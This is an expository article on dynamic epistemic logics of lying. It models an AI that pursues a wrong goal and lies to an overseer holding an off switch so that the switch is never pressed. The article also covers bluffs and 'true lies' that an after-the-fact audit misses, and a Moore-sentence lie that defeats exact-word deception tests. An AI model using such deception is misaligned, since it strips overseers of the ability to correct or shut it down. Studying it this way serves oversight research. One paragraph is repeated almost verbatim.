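# Dynamic epistemic logics of lying and deception as models of an AI misleading its overseers

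## How belief and changes of belief are modelled

Dynamic epistemic logic is a branch of modal logic that studies how events change what agents know and believe. It builds on epistemic logic, which describes what agents believe at a fixed moment, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. The dynamic version adds operations, such as a public statement or a secret message, that turn one such description into another. Puzzles about muddy children and hidden playing cards, in which everybody tells the truth, motivated much of the early work. The logic can also model lies, which makes it a candidate for describing an AI system that misleads its overseers.

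In this scenario, an overseer has a working off switch that the AI cannot disable. The AI can still influence what the overseer believes, and so whether the overseer ever sees a reason to press the switch. Inspecting the hardware alone would not reveal this problem. Describing it takes a language that covers the facts, the overseer's beliefs about them, and how a statement from the AI can give the overseer false beliefs.

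### Worlds and arrows

*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) writes an epistemic model as M = (S, R, V). S is a set of possible worlds. R gives each agent a set of arrows between worlds. An arrow for agent a from s to t means that if s were the actual world, agent a would think the actual world might be t. V specifies which basic facts hold in each world. The modeller also marks one world as actual.

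Belief then has an exact definition. Agent a believes φ at world s, written B_a φ, when φ is true in every world that a's arrows from s reach:

M, s ⊨ B_a φ if and only if M, t ⊨ φ for every t with R_a(s, t).

An agent is uncertain about φ when one arrow leads to a world where φ holds and another to a world where it fails.

The formula φ may contain belief operators. B_b B_a φ is true at s if φ is true at every world reached by following one of b's arrows from s and then one of a's. One set of arrows per agent therefore represents beliefs at every level. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* points out that, as a result, removing a single arrow of a's changes what a believes and can also change what others believe about a.

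The definition idealises agents by making them believe everything that follows logically from their beliefs, since those consequences are true in every world the agent considers possible. Plaza (1989), in *Logics of public communications*, accepts this and calls the agents logically omniscient. No real overseer is, but the idealisation has one merit here. When the overseer in the model goes wrong, the cause must be its information rather than sloppy reasoning. For the AI, B_a represents only which possibilities its information leaves open and implies nothing about an inner life.

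### Why false belief needs a missing loop

Conditions on the arrows translate into conditions on belief. Logicians usually ask three things of a consistent believer who is aware of her own beliefs, and the models that meet all three form the class KD45:

- From every world the agent has at least one arrow (seriality). She then never believes both φ and ¬φ.
- If her arrows lead from s to t and from t to u, one also leads from s to u (transitivity). If she believes φ, she believes that she believes it.
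- If her arrows lead from s to t and from s to u, one also leads from t to u (the euclidean property). If she does not believe φ, she believes that she does not.

The class S5 replaces seriality with the stronger requirement that every world has an arrow to itself. Together with the euclidean property, this divides the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. Logicians use S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief.

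S5 models cannot represent a deceived overseer because they require every world to have an arrow to itself. Suppose that agent a believes φ at world s, although φ is false there. By the definition of belief, φ is true in every world that a's arrows from s reach, so none of those arrows can lead back to s. An agent with a false belief about the actual world therefore does not consider that world possible.

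### An AI, an overseer and an inspector

The following example has three agents: an AI a, an overseer b who holds the off switch, and an inspector c. The proposition m stands for "the AI pursues a goal other than the one assigned". The example is new, but *On the Logic of Lying*, by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, uses a model of nearly the same shape, in which one agent knows a fact and two others do not.

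The model has two worlds. In the m-world the AI pursues the wrong goal; in the not-m world it pursues the assigned one. The m-world is actual. The AI and the inspector know which world is actual and the overseer does not, which gives these arrows:

- a and c: from the m-world to itself, and from the not-m world to itself.
- b: from each world to itself and to the other one.

The diagram of this model has two dots, with a loop at each dot for every agent and a double-headed arrow between the dots for b alone. The model belongs to S5, so no agent in it holds a false belief, although the overseer lacks information.

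Three formulas show how evaluation works at the m-world.

B_a m is true because the AI's only arrow from the m-world leads back to the m-world, where m holds. B_c m is true for the same reason.

The overseer b believes neither m nor ¬m, so ¬B_b m ∧ ¬B_b ¬m is true. An agent believes a proposition when it is true in every world the agent's arrows reach. The overseer's arrows reach both worlds, and m is true in one and false in the other.

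B_b(B_a m ∨ B_a ¬m) is also true. The overseer's arrows lead to both worlds, so the part in brackets must hold in both. It does, because the AI believes m in the m-world, and its single loop in the not-m world makes B_a ¬m true there. So b is sure that the AI knows what its goal is, without knowing which goal that is. This gives b a motive for asking the AI and some reason to take the answer seriously. The example assumes that the AI has reliable access to its own goals, which may not be true of a real system.

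The logic does not specify when the overseer b presses the switch, so the model needs a separate rule for this. If b presses only on believing m, b does not press in this model, and the AI only has to keep quiet to keep running. If b is more cautious and presses whenever m is still possible, that is, whenever B_b ¬m fails, b presses right away. To keep running, the AI then has to bring about B_b ¬m, which is a false belief because m is true. The cautious rule is more interesting for modelling deception because silence is no longer enough.

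### Announcing something true

The simplest change of belief is a public announcement: all agents receive the same information at the same moment, and it is common knowledge that they do. In the original treatment, an announcement of φ deletes every world where φ is false, along with all arrows into or out of those worlds. The facts in the surviving worlds stay as they were. Logicians write [!φ]ψ for "after the announcement of φ, ψ holds", with this truth condition:

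M, s ⊨ [!φ]ψ if and only if, whenever φ is true at s, ψ is true at s in the reduced model M|φ.

In the example, announcing m removes the not-m world and b's arrows to and from it. Only the m-world remains, with one loop for each agent. The overseer's only arrow leads to this world, where m holds, so B_b m is true. Under both switch rules, b should now press.

Who speaks makes no difference in this example. Plaza's agents make only honest statements, meaning that they know what they say, and an honest statement of m by agent i deletes the worlds where i does not know m. The AI and the inspector each know m only in the world where m is true. A confession by the AI, a report by the inspector and a message from an anonymous, reliable source would therefore all delete the world where m is false.

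This operation is usually called "truthful public announcement", which van Ditmarsch (2020), in *To Be Announced*, calls a misnomer. A statement is truthful if the speaker believes it, but the formal condition above requires only that it be true. When speakers can be mistaken or lie, a statement can be one without being the other.

Announcements also obey rules that let one compute their effects without building the new model. The important one concerns belief:

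[!φ]B_a ψ ↔ (φ → B_a [!φ]ψ).

For the overseer and m, the rule turns [!m]B_b m into m → B_b [!m]m. A companion rule for basic facts turns [!m]m into m → m, so the whole formula becomes m → B_b(m → m), which is true at every world of every model. Announcing a basic fact therefore always produces belief in it. Plaza showed that such rules can remove every announcement from a formula, leaving an equivalent formula in ordinary epistemic logic. This translation makes some formulas exponentially longer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix E*.

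The words "plain fact" matter in that sentence. Suppose the inspector announces "m, and the overseer does not believe it", or m ∧ ¬B_b m. This is true in the m-world and false in the not-m world, so the announcement removes the not-m world. Afterwards b believes m, which makes the inspector's true announcement false. Such sentences are called Moore sentences, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, and they show that "after an announcement of φ, everyone believes φ" cannot be a general law.

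### Why deleting worlds fails for falsehoods

If the announcement is ¬m instead, and the m-world is still actual, the operation deletes the actual world along with every other world where ¬m is false. This leaves no actual world at which to evaluate what b believes. By convention, the truth condition for [!φ]ψ makes the formula true whenever φ is false at the actual world. Since ¬m is false there, [!¬m]ψ is true for every ψ. After the false announcement, it is therefore true that b believes ¬m, but also that b believes m, and every unrelated falsehood is true as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) describes this as everything following from a falsehood. The convention is logically harmless, but it doesn't show what a lie does to b's beliefs.

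If the "actual" label were moved to the surviving world, where the AI pursues its assigned goal, the model would represent the AI's announcement that it was aligned as having made it aligned.

An agent can have a false belief only if the actual world has no loop for that agent, meaning that the agent doesn't consider the actual world possible. Deleting worlds never removes a loop from a world that survives, so an S5 model stays in S5 after any sequence of true announcements. In *Tale of Wonders*, van Ditmarsch concludes that no semantics that works by eliminating worlds can represent a lie that somebody believes if it starts from a model where all belief is correct.

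### Deleting arrows instead

The alternative keeps every world and deletes only arrows, namely those that point to a world where the announced formula is false. Kooi (2008), in *Expressivity and completeness for public update logics via reduction axioms*, gives the definition for ordinary epistemic models. For each agent a, the new set of arrows is

R_a^φ = {(s, t) in R_a : φ is true at t}.

The update does not depend on whether φ is true at the actual world. In Kooi's reading, the agents take the information to be true, and they may be wrong.

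Applying it to the announcement of ¬m, and for the moment only to the overseer's arrows, removes the two of b's four arrows that point to the m-world: the loop at the m-world and the arrow from the not-m world. The arrow from the m-world to the not-m world and the loop at the not-m world remain.

At the m-world, which still exists and is still actual, b's only arrow leads to a world where the AI pursues its assigned goal. So m and B_b ¬m are both true, which is the false belief that deleting worlds could not produce. The overseer's arrows still meet the three KD45 conditions, so b's beliefs are consistent and b is aware of them. Under the cautious rule, b was going to press the switch but now does not.

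The same diagram also gives the nested beliefs. In the not-m world the AI and the inspector both believe ¬m, so B_b B_a ¬m and B_b B_c ¬m are true at the m-world. That is, the overseer believes that the AI is sincere and that the inspector agrees. The arrows for the AI and the inspector have not changed. Each has a loop at the m-world, where the overseer believes ¬m, so both know that the overseer has a false belief. This fits a situation in which the AI speaks to the overseer within the inspector's hearing, but not one in which it sends a private message that the inspector doesn't suspect. Modelling the private message would require an arrow for the inspector to a world in which the overseer has heard nothing, and the two-world model has no such world.

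The deletion has to be restricted to b's arrows. If it applied to everyone, the AI and the inspector would each lose their only arrow from the m-world. An agent without arrows believes every formula, because no world is left to serve as a counterexample, so the AI would believe its own false statement and every other falsehood. Van Ditmarsch notes that the operation works for any chosen subset of the agents, so the restriction needs no addition to the formalism. The modeller still has to decide which agents take the statement at face value.

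Van Ditmarsch states that whenever an announced formula φ is true at the actual world, deleting arrows and deleting worlds give models in which the same formulas are true at that world. For example, if m is true and is announced by deleting arrows, the not-m world stays in the model, but no agent has an arrow to it from the m-world. Its presence therefore doesn't affect the truth of any formula evaluated at the m-world. The models produced by the two methods are called bisimilar.

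The rule for computing beliefs shows where they part ways. For deleted arrows, with [φ] standing for the new operation, Kooi gives it as

[φ]B_a ψ ↔ B_a(φ → [φ]ψ).

Plaza's rule puts φ outside the belief operator, as a test on the actual world, whereas this rule puts it inside, as a test on the worlds that the agent considers possible. The agent therefore rules out every world where φ is false, whether or not φ is actually true. The new operation adds no expressive power, because its rules also translate every formula back into plain epistemic logic. But as van Ditmarsch and colleagues observe, it can turn an S5 model into a KD45 model, which Plaza's announcement never does.

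Both methods fail when someone tries to undo the deception. Suppose the inspector now tells b the truth, m. Both of b's remaining arrows lead to the not-m world, so the announcement deletes them. The overseer's beliefs were false but consistent, and now they include everything, both m and ¬m. The two switch rules therefore conflict, since b should press because b believes m, and should not press because b believes ¬m. In technical terms, KD45 is not closed under announcements. A safety argument cannot ignore this, because the model breaks when a deceived overseer receives a truthful warning. Any repair has to specify what a listener does with information that contradicts her present beliefs.

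Neither kind of deletion changes the facts. This is right for a statement about the AI's goal, which leaves the goal as it was. But pressing the switch does change the facts, so modelling it requires an update that changes what is true in a world. Kooi studies such updates, which he calls public substitutions. One of his examples is a light switch that a blind person and a sighted person both hear somebody flick.

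### Where the methods come from

The logic of knowledge goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka in the early 1960s. Plaza added the first operator for announcements in 1989, and Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld independently arrived at a similar logic in 1997. Theirs also allowed false announcements, and messages to part of the group, where the others did not consider it possible that anyone had learned anything. It used structures from a non-standard set theory instead of epistemic models, and the arrow-deleting clause above is a later, simpler version. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, their system is strictly a logic of changing belief rather than knowledge, since only truths can be known. In 1998, Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki brought public, group and private announcements together over ordinary epistemic models. They described an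 event in the same way as a situation, with a set of events that might be happening and arrows for the events each agent considers possible. These action models are now the dominant approach, and they can represent the private message that the two-world example could not.

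## Lies, bluffs and truthful statements as changes to a model

Deleting arrows describes how the overseer accepts a statement, true or false, but doesn't show whether anyone lied, so representing a lie also requires a condition on the speaker. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues take this condition from Augustine, for whom lying that φ means saying φ while believing φ is false and intending the listener to believe φ. They model only the speaker's belief, because modelling the intention requires a further relation for what agents prefer.

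### Lies from outside the model

The simplest liar is not one of the agents in the model. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues treat the speaker as an observer who can see which world is actual and is never wrong. For such a speaker, "she believes φ to be false" amounts to "φ is false". They write [¡φ]ψ for "after the lie that φ, ψ holds", inverting the exclamation mark of the truthful announcement [!φ]:

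M, s ⊨ [¡φ]ψ if and only if, whenever φ is false at s, ψ is true at s in M^φ.

Here M^φ is the model M without the arrows that point to worlds where φ is false. Replacing "false at s" with "true at s" gives the truthful announcement. Kooi's operation [φ] ignores the truth value of φ at the actual world, so [φ]ψ holds exactly when [!φ]ψ and [¡φ]ψ both hold.

As with announcements, there are rules for computing the effects of a lie without building the new model. A lie leaves basic facts as they were, so [¡φ]p reduces to ¬φ → p. The rule for belief is more interesting:

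[¡φ]B_b ψ ↔ (¬φ → B_b[!φ]ψ).

The left side contains a lie and the right side a truthful announcement, because the listener believes the lie is a truthful announcement. When φ is ¬m, the right side becomes m → B_b[!¬m]¬m, which is always true for the same reason that announcing a basic fact always produces belief in it. An outsider who lies about the AI's goal therefore always convinces this kind of listener.

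Sometimes the listener ends up convinced of too much. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues derive the exact condition, writing ⊥ for a contradiction:

[φ]B_b ⊥ ↔ B_b ¬φ.

After hearing φ, b believes a contradiction exactly when b already believed ¬φ. This happened when the inspector truthfully warned an overseer who had already accepted the lie.

### Why the liar has to be in the model

An observer who is never wrong or uncertain represents an AI poorly. The AI's honest statements can still be modelled as the observer's statements about what the AI believes, and logicians commonly represent "a truthfully says φ" as an outsider's true announcement of B_a φ. Van Ditmarsch shows that this method fails for lies.

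Suppose we represent the AI's lie "not m" as an outsider's lie that the AI believes ¬m, written B_a ¬m. An outsider's lie must be false, and this one is, because the AI does not believe ¬m at the m-world. B_a ¬m is true only in the not-m world, so the update deletes every arrow to the m-world. The overseer then falsely believes ¬m, as intended. But the AI's only arrow from the m-world was its loop there, which the update also deletes, so the AI now believes everything, including its own lie.

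The same problem arises for an AI that has no opinion about m. If it is aware of its own beliefs, it believes that it does not believe ¬m, so by the condition above its beliefs become inconsistent when it hears B_a ¬m announced. The outsider's lie also has too weak a precondition. It requires only that a does not believe φ, which is true both of a speaker who believes φ is false and of one who has no opinion about φ.

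### Agent announcement logic

Van Ditmarsch's agent announcement logic puts the speaker in the model and distinguishes three kinds of statement by what the speaker believes:

| Agent a's statement that φ | Notation | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | [!_a φ] | B_a φ |
| Lying | [¡_a φ] | B_a ¬φ |
| Bluffing | [¡!_a φ] | ¬(B_a φ ∨ B_a ¬φ) |

A speaker with consistent beliefs meets exactly one of these preconditions at each world. Van Ditmarsch does not also require that the listener consider φ possible for a statement to be a lie, because the speaker may be unable to tell whether the listener does.

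All three kinds of statement change the arrows in the same way. The speaker's arrows stay as they are, and each listener b keeps only the arrows that point to worlds where the speaker believes φ:

R′_a = R_a, and R′_b = {(s, t) in R_b : B_a φ is true at t}.

Writing M_a^φ for the resulting model, the truth condition for a lie is

M, s ⊨ [¡_a φ]ψ if and only if, whenever B_a ¬φ is true at s, ψ is true at s in M_a^φ.

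The conditions for truthful and bluffing statements differ only in their preconditions. An outside observer is a speaker whose only arrow from each world leads back to that world, because for her B_a φ and φ are true in the same worlds. The AI in the two-world example has only these arrows, so deleting b's arrows to worlds where the statement is false gave the right result there. The two logics give different results once the AI can be unsure or wrong about m.

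The rules for a listener's beliefs are:

- [!_a φ]B_b ψ ↔ (B_a φ → B_b[!_a φ]ψ)
- [¡_a φ]B_b ψ ↔ (B_a ¬φ → B_b[!_a φ]ψ)
- [¡!_a φ]B_b ψ ↔ (¬(B_a φ ∨ B_a ¬φ) → B_b[!_a φ]ψ)

And for the speaker's own beliefs:

- [!_a φ]B_a ψ ↔ (B_a φ → B_a[!_a φ]ψ)
- [¡_a φ]B_a ψ ↔ (B_a ¬φ → B_a[¡_a φ]ψ)
- [¡!_a φ]B_a ψ ↔ (¬(B_a φ ∨ B_a ¬φ) → B_a[¡!_a φ]ψ)

In the listener's rules, the operator inside the belief is always the truthful one, even if the speaker was lying or bluffing. In the speaker's rules, the same operator appears on both sides, so a liar knows that she is lying and a bluffer knows that she is bluffing. This depends on introspection, because a speaker who believed ¬φ without believing that she believed it would consider possible some worlds in which her statement was not a lie, and the rule would not account for what happens in those worlds.

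These rules, together with similar ones for facts, negation and conjunction, translate every formula into ordinary epistemic logic, as Plaza's do for announcements. Adding these rules to a complete proof system for belief in K45, the class of models with transitive and euclidean arrows, therefore gives a complete system for the whole logic.

The argument fails for KD45. Deleting arrows preserves transitivity and the euclidean property but may leave a listener with no arrows. In KD45 the formula ¬B_b ⊥, "b does not believe a contradiction", is true everywhere and so would be a theorem. The proof system also lets one put any statement operator in front of a theorem, which would yield [¡_a φ]¬B_b ⊥. But this formula is false when a lies to b and b is sure that a does not believe φ, because b then loses every arrow. In a 2010 draft, van Ditmarsch and colleagues still paired their rules for an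 outsider's lies with the KD45 axioms, which they later replaced with the minimal axioms for belief.

*Dynamics of lying* (2014), the journal version of van Ditmarsch's paper, treats this breakdown as specific to credulous listeners. Skeptical and revising listeners keep their beliefs consistent, but this requires a more complicated update.

### Statements as events

So far, the rule for changing arrows has assumed that listeners take every statement to be truthful. An action model represents this assumption explicitly, as an arrow between possible events. The model (E, R, pre) consists of a set E of events, arrows R between these events for each agent, and a precondition pre(e) for each event e. An arrow for b from e to f means that if e is happening, b thinks f may be happening.

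An epistemic model and an action model combine by *product update*:

1. Pair each world t with each event e whose precondition is true at t. These pairs (t, e) are the new worlds.
2. Draw an arrow for an agent from (t, e) to (u, f) if that agent had an arrow from t to u and one from e to f.
3. Copy the basic facts of t to (t, e).
4. Mark the pair of the actual world and the actual event as the new actual world.

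An agent considers a new situation possible if she considered the old world possible and thinks the event may have happened there. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use a version in which an event can also change basic facts, so pressing the off switch could also be an event.

The action model for a's statement that φ has three events (truth, lie and bluff), with the preconditions in the table above. The speaker has a loop at each event and no other arrows, so she always knows which one is happening. The listener has one arrow from each event, always to truth. Van Ditmarsch proves that product update with this model makes the same formulas true as agent announcement logic does.

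The rules for belief then follow from a general rule from Baltag, Moss and Solecki. An agent believes ψ after event e if and only if, provided that pre(e) is true, she believes beforehand that ψ would hold after every event she cannot rule out when e happens. When the speaker lies, the only event the listener cannot rule out is truth, which gives the listener's rule for lies.

### The AI says "not m"

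In the running example, the m-world is actual and b has arrows between both worlds. The AI tells b that it pursues its assigned goal, so φ is ¬m. The event truth requires B_a ¬m, lie requires B_a m, and bluff requires that the AI believe neither m nor ¬m.

In the m-world the AI believes m, so only the lie event can happen there. In the not-m world it believes ¬m, so only the truth event can happen there. The bluff event cannot happen in either world, because the AI is certain whether m is true in both. The new model therefore has two worlds, (m-world, lie) and (not-m world, truth), and the first is the actual world.

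**The AI's arrows.** The AI has a loop at each world in the original model and at each event, so it has a loop at each world-event pair in the updated model.

The overseer, b, had arrows between all worlds, but its only arrows between events led to the truth event. So from both pairs, b's only arrow leads to (not-m world, truth).

For the AI and the overseer, this model is the same as the one after the arrow deletion, so b again believes ¬m, believes the AI is sincere and, under the cautious rule, leaves the switch alone. In the world b considers actual, the AI also believes that b believes ¬m, so b believes the conversation has led them to agree. In fact, the AI believes m and believes that b has been deceived.

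If the AI had pursued its assigned goal and said so, the update would have given the same diagram with the other world marked as actual. The overseer's arrows from both worlds lead to the same world, so b believes the same things after the lie as b would have after an honest report. The overseer therefore cannot catch the lie by reflecting on those beliefs.

In van Ditmarsch's model, the speaker addresses everyone else at once, and every listener has the arrows just given to b. These arrows don't work for the inspector, c, who knows m. From the m-world, c's only arrow leads back to it, and the truth event cannot happen there because the AI does not believe ¬m. A credulous inspector would therefore lose every arrow and believe everything. The example instead gives c the same arrows between events as the AI. This changes van Ditmarsch's model to fit an inspector who knows the facts and knows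 that the AI knows them. The inspector then recognizes that the AI is lying.

For a bluff, the example needs an AI that does not know its own goal. We therefore add two worlds, one where m is true and one where it is false. The AI cannot tell these two worlds apart, and b considers all four worlds possible. If the AI says "not m" in either new world, it is bluffing. The AI believes ¬m only in the original not-m world, so after the statement all of b's arrows lead there. The overseer then believes ¬m and believes that the AI knows it. If the bluff happens to be correct, the first belief is true, but b is still wrong to believe that the AI knows ¬m. Bluffing may be a more realistic failure than lying for systems that report on themselves without reliable access to what they report.

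The deception in these cases depends on b's arrows between events, and an overseer could have different arrows. Suppose b has an arrow from every event to every event. In the two-world example, b then keeps the arrows between (m-world, lie) and (not-m world, truth) and is as uncertain about m as before, so the cautious overseer presses the switch.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues find this pattern in a simplified game of Liar's Dice. One player tosses a coin, looks at it in secret and announces heads or tails, and the opponent may challenge a claim of heads. Everyone expects lies, so in their logical model an announcement changes nobody's beliefs about the coin. In their game-theoretic analysis, however, the tosser's best strategy is to announce heads every time the coin lands heads and a third of the time it lands tails. A claim of heads is then true three times in four, so an opponent who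 ignores it misses useful information. Plain arrows can represent full trust or none, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues suggest using probabilities for the degrees of trust in between. An overseer who knows that the AI sometimes lies is in much the same position as the opponent.

### Lies and mistakes

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. If the AI believes m and says "not m", it lies, even if m is false and the statement is therefore true. If it believes ¬m when m is true, saying "not m" is an honest mistake. Van Ditmarsch writes this case as ¬φ ∧ B_a φ, where φ is the statement and a is the speaker. The speaker can always tell a lie from an honest mistake because she knows what she believes.

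It is harder for the listener, b, to tell a lie from a mistake. If b believes ¬φ ∧ B_a φ, b thinks that a is mistaken, and if b believes B_a ¬φ, b thinks that a is lying. But b may be wrong in either case. Van Ditmarsch points out that b can *know* whether a lied or was mistaken only with some prior knowledge, as in a card game where everyone knows at the outset who has seen which cards.

The possibility of a mistake also limits what a lie can achieve. After a statement that φ, the listener deletes the worlds where the speaker does not believe φ, and these need not be the worlds where φ is false. For the AI's lie about its goal, the listener's rule works out as

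[¡_a ¬m]B_b ¬m ↔ (B_a m → B_b(B_a ¬m → ¬m)).

So when the AI lies, b comes to believe ¬m only if b was already sure that, if the AI believed ¬m, it would be right about its goal. In the two-world example, b is sure of this because the AI's beliefs are correct in both worlds.

Suppose we add a world x in which m is true but the AI believes ¬m. This represents an AI that pursues the wrong goal without being aware of it. The overseer b considers x possible along with the original two worlds, and the original m-world is still the actual one. After the AI's lie, b keeps the arrows to the ¬m-world and to x, since the AI believes ¬m in both. b is now wrongly convinced that the AI is honest, but still considers m possible and so presses the switch. Doubt about whether the AI knows its own goal protects b here, but it also leads b to press the switch unnecessarily when the AI is aligned and says so.

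### Statements about beliefs

In all these definitions φ may itself be about beliefs, which makes statements harder to classify. If an AI is unsure whether m is true, it bluffs by saying "not m" but lies by saying "I believe that not m", because it knows that it has no such belief. Yet for introspective speakers B_a ¬m and B_a B_a ¬m are true in the same worlds, so the two statements delete the same arrows. Van Ditmarsch would prefer to classify both as bluffs. He shows that every statement has a counterpart without the redundant reference to the speaker's own beliefs, and proposes to judge the speaker by that version.

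Moore sentences, of the form "p, and you do not believe that p", cause a different problem. Suppose the AI tells b, "My goal is the assigned one, and you do not believe it", or ¬m ∧ ¬B_b ¬m. The m-world is actual, so the AI is lying. In the not-m world, before the statement, the sentence is true and the AI believes it, so b's arrows to that world remain and those to the m-world are removed. The overseer comes to believe ¬m, as after the simpler lie. But b does not believe the full sentence, because its second half denies a belief that b now has. For this reason van Ditmarsch counts such a lie as successful if the listener believes p. A test for deception that checked whether b believes the AI's exact words would miss this case.

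Some false statements even become true because someone makes them. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2016), in *True Lies*, study these with an outside speaker and a credulous audience, and sort formulas by what announcing them does to their truth value:

| Before the announcement | After it | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Successful | p |
| True | False | Self-refuting | p ∧ ¬B_b p |
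| False | True | True lie | p ∨ B_b p |
| False | False | Impossible lie | p |

A basic fact p appears twice because no statement changes whether it is true. People can tell an "impossible lie"; the name means only that the lie stays false after it is told, as the AI's "not m" does.

By contrast, announcing p ∨ B_b p when it is false makes it true if b is introspective. Suppose the formula is false, so p is false and b does not believe p. Since b is introspective, b also does not believe p in any of the worlds b considers possible, so the formula is true only in those where p is true. The announcement leaves b with arrows only to p-worlds, so b now believes p and the disjunction is true.

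In the running example, the AI could say, "Either my goal is the assigned one, or you believe that it is." At the m-world, both halves are false when the AI speaks. Once the overseer b accepts the statement, b believes ¬m, which makes the second half true. This is the same false belief that the plain lie would have produced, but an auditor who compared the AI's words with the facts after the conversation would find nothing false in them. To decide whether an AI has lied, an auditor has to check its statement against the model as it was before the AI spoke.

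The simpler sentence "you believe that my goal is the assigned one" also becomes true when announced to an overseer who does not believe it, but only by making the overseer's beliefs inconsistent. The overseer knows that the sentence is false, so accepting it deletes every arrow. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore single out believable true lies, which the audience considers possible beforehand and which leave its beliefs consistent. They also prove that true lies depend on introspection. With no conditions on the arrows, only formulas that can never be false satisfy the definition.

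Ågotnes and colleagues prove that for any infinite sequence of truth values, there is a formula and a KD45 model in which repeatedly announcing the formula makes it take those values in order, while the audience's beliefs stay consistent. The same statement can therefore be false the first time, true the second and false the third, even though no basic fact has changed.

Lies can also come true by changing what people do. In another example from *True Lies*, two friends are undecided about going to a party, and each hears the false claim that the other is going. Both then decide to go. Ågotnes and colleagues model this by combining private announcements with events that change facts.

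### Lying about consecutive numbers

Van Ditmarsch works through a riddle that involves several of these effects. Anne and Bill each privately hear a whole number, zero or higher, and they know that the numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3, so Anne thinks Bill has 1 or 3, and Bill thinks Anne has 2 or 4.

Suppose Anne opens with the lie "I know your number." Only someone with 0 could know this at the start, because the other number would have to be 1. Bill has already ruled out that Anne has 0, so he loses all his arrows, which here means that he has caught her lying. Anne could not have foreseen this because, as far as she knew, Bill could have had 1, in which case he would have believed her and concluded that she had 0.

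Now suppose Anne begins truthfully with "I do not know your number", and Bill answers with the lie "I know your number." Anne finds this possible, because if Bill had 1, he would have learned from her opening statement that she did not have 0 and so must have 2. She concludes that he has 1 and announces that she knows his number. She is honestly mistaken, but her announcement lets Bill rule out that she has 4. If she had 4, she would have thought that he had 3 or 5, and he could not have known her number with either, so she would have caught his lie. Because she believed it, she must have 2, and Bill now knows her number, as he had falsely claimed.

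## How the listener responds: accepting, rejecting or revising

In the number riddle, Bill catches Anne's lie because it contradicts what he already believes, and the model represents this by deleting all his arrows. This makes his beliefs inconsistent, which is a poor way to represent someone who has just detected a lie. Van Ditmarsch therefore distinguishes three ways to respond to a statement that contradicts one's beliefs. A credulous listener accepts it even if her beliefs become inconsistent. A skeptical listener rejects it and keeps her beliefs as they were. A revising listener accepts it and gives up the beliefs that conflict with it.

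Van Ditmarsch illustrates the extremes with fiction. In a Grimm fairy tale, a crab chases a hare running at full speed, which nobody believes. In the film *The Invention of Lying*, a man tells a bank clerk that he has $800 in his account. Her screen shows $300, but she pays him and apologises for the error. Other characters believe a claim, then its negation, then the claim again. Van Ditmarsch calls them extremely credulous, but in the terms just given they are revising listeners, because a credulous listener's beliefs would have become inconsistent at the negation.

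### The credulous listener

When the AI says "not m" and the inspector then truthfully says "m", the beliefs of the credulous overseer b become inconsistent, because the second statement deletes all the arrows that the first one left. The same happens if the inspector speaks first. After "m", b's arrows all lead to the m-world. The AI's "not m" then deletes them, because it deletes every arrow to a world where the AI does not believe ¬m, including the m-world.

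The same thing happens if the inspector speaks first. After the inspector says "m", all of b's arrows lead to the m-world. When the AI then says "not m", this deletes every arrow to a world where the AI does not believe ¬m. The m-world is such a world, so b has no arrows left.

A credulous listener loses every arrow only when sure that the speaker does not believe the statement; thinking the statement false is not enough. The two conditions coincide in the two-world example because both speakers are right about m in both worlds.

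The damage is also permanent, because deleting more arrows cannot restore the lost ones. However many honest reports arrive later, b will still believe everything. Van Ditmarsch points out that the logic itself remains consistent. The beliefs of the AI and the inspector also remain consistent, and both know what has happened to b.

### The skeptical listener

One remedy, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to add a precondition that restricts announcements, for a single listener b, to formulas of the form φ ∧ ¬B_b ¬φ, meaning that φ is true and b considers it possible. If b's arrows are serial and euclidean, they remain so after any such announcement, so b's beliefs stay consistent.

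This keeps unbelievable statements out of the language without saying how b reacts to one. Van Ditmarsch's skeptical listener does react: b comes to believe φ if b considered φ possible before, and otherwise changes nothing. He credits earlier studies of such unbelievable updates to Steiner and to Kooi and Renne. For statements by agents in the model, a matching rule for the arrows is:

- If b has an arrow to some world where the speaker believes φ, b keeps only the arrows to such worlds.
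- If b has no such arrow, b's arrows stay as they are.

Under this rule, b always keeps at least one arrow. If b's arrows met the KD45 conditions before the statement, they still meet them afterwards, because all the worlds b considers possible have arrows to the same worlds and the rule applies to each of them in the same way.

If the AI speaks first, its "not m" leaves b with arrows only to the not-m world. The inspector does not believe m in that world, so b rejects the inspector's "m" and continues to believe ¬m. If the inspector speaks first, b believes m and rejects the AI's "not m".

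Rejecting a statement also commits b to a view of the speaker. Van Ditmarsch remarks that a skeptic who already believes the opposite has to decide whether the speaker is mistaken, bluffing or lying. In the two-world model, the inspector is right about m in both worlds, so an overseer who believes ¬m must also believe that the inspector believes ¬m and lied in saying m. The AI's lie thus makes b believe that the honest inspector is lying, even though the AI never mentioned the inspector. If the inspector speaks first, the same reasoning leads b to conclude correctly that the AI lied.

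So the skeptic can keep the first statement without allowing for the possibility that the inspector errs. The skeptic needs to allow for that only to reach the more charitable conclusion that the inspector made an honest mistake.

### Ranking the possibilities

A revising listener needs a way to choose a new belief when an old one turns out to be false. Ordinary epistemic models don't provide one, because a world either has an arrow leading to it or does not. *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth* (Baltag and Smets, 2011) uses plausibility models, which rank the worlds. For a single agent, such a model has a finite set of worlds, a list of the facts true in each, an actual world, and an ordering ≤, where s ≤ t means that the agent considers s at least as plausible as t. Any two worlds are comparable, and ties are allowed.

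The model then supports three attitudes:

- b *knows* φ if φ is true in every world of the model.
- b *believes* φ if φ is true in all the most plausible worlds.
- b believes φ *conditionally on ψ*, written B_b^ψ φ, if φ is true in all the most plausible worlds among those where ψ is true.

When there are several agents, each has its own ordering, which only has to compare the worlds that agent cannot rule out. An agent knows whatever is true in all of those worlds.

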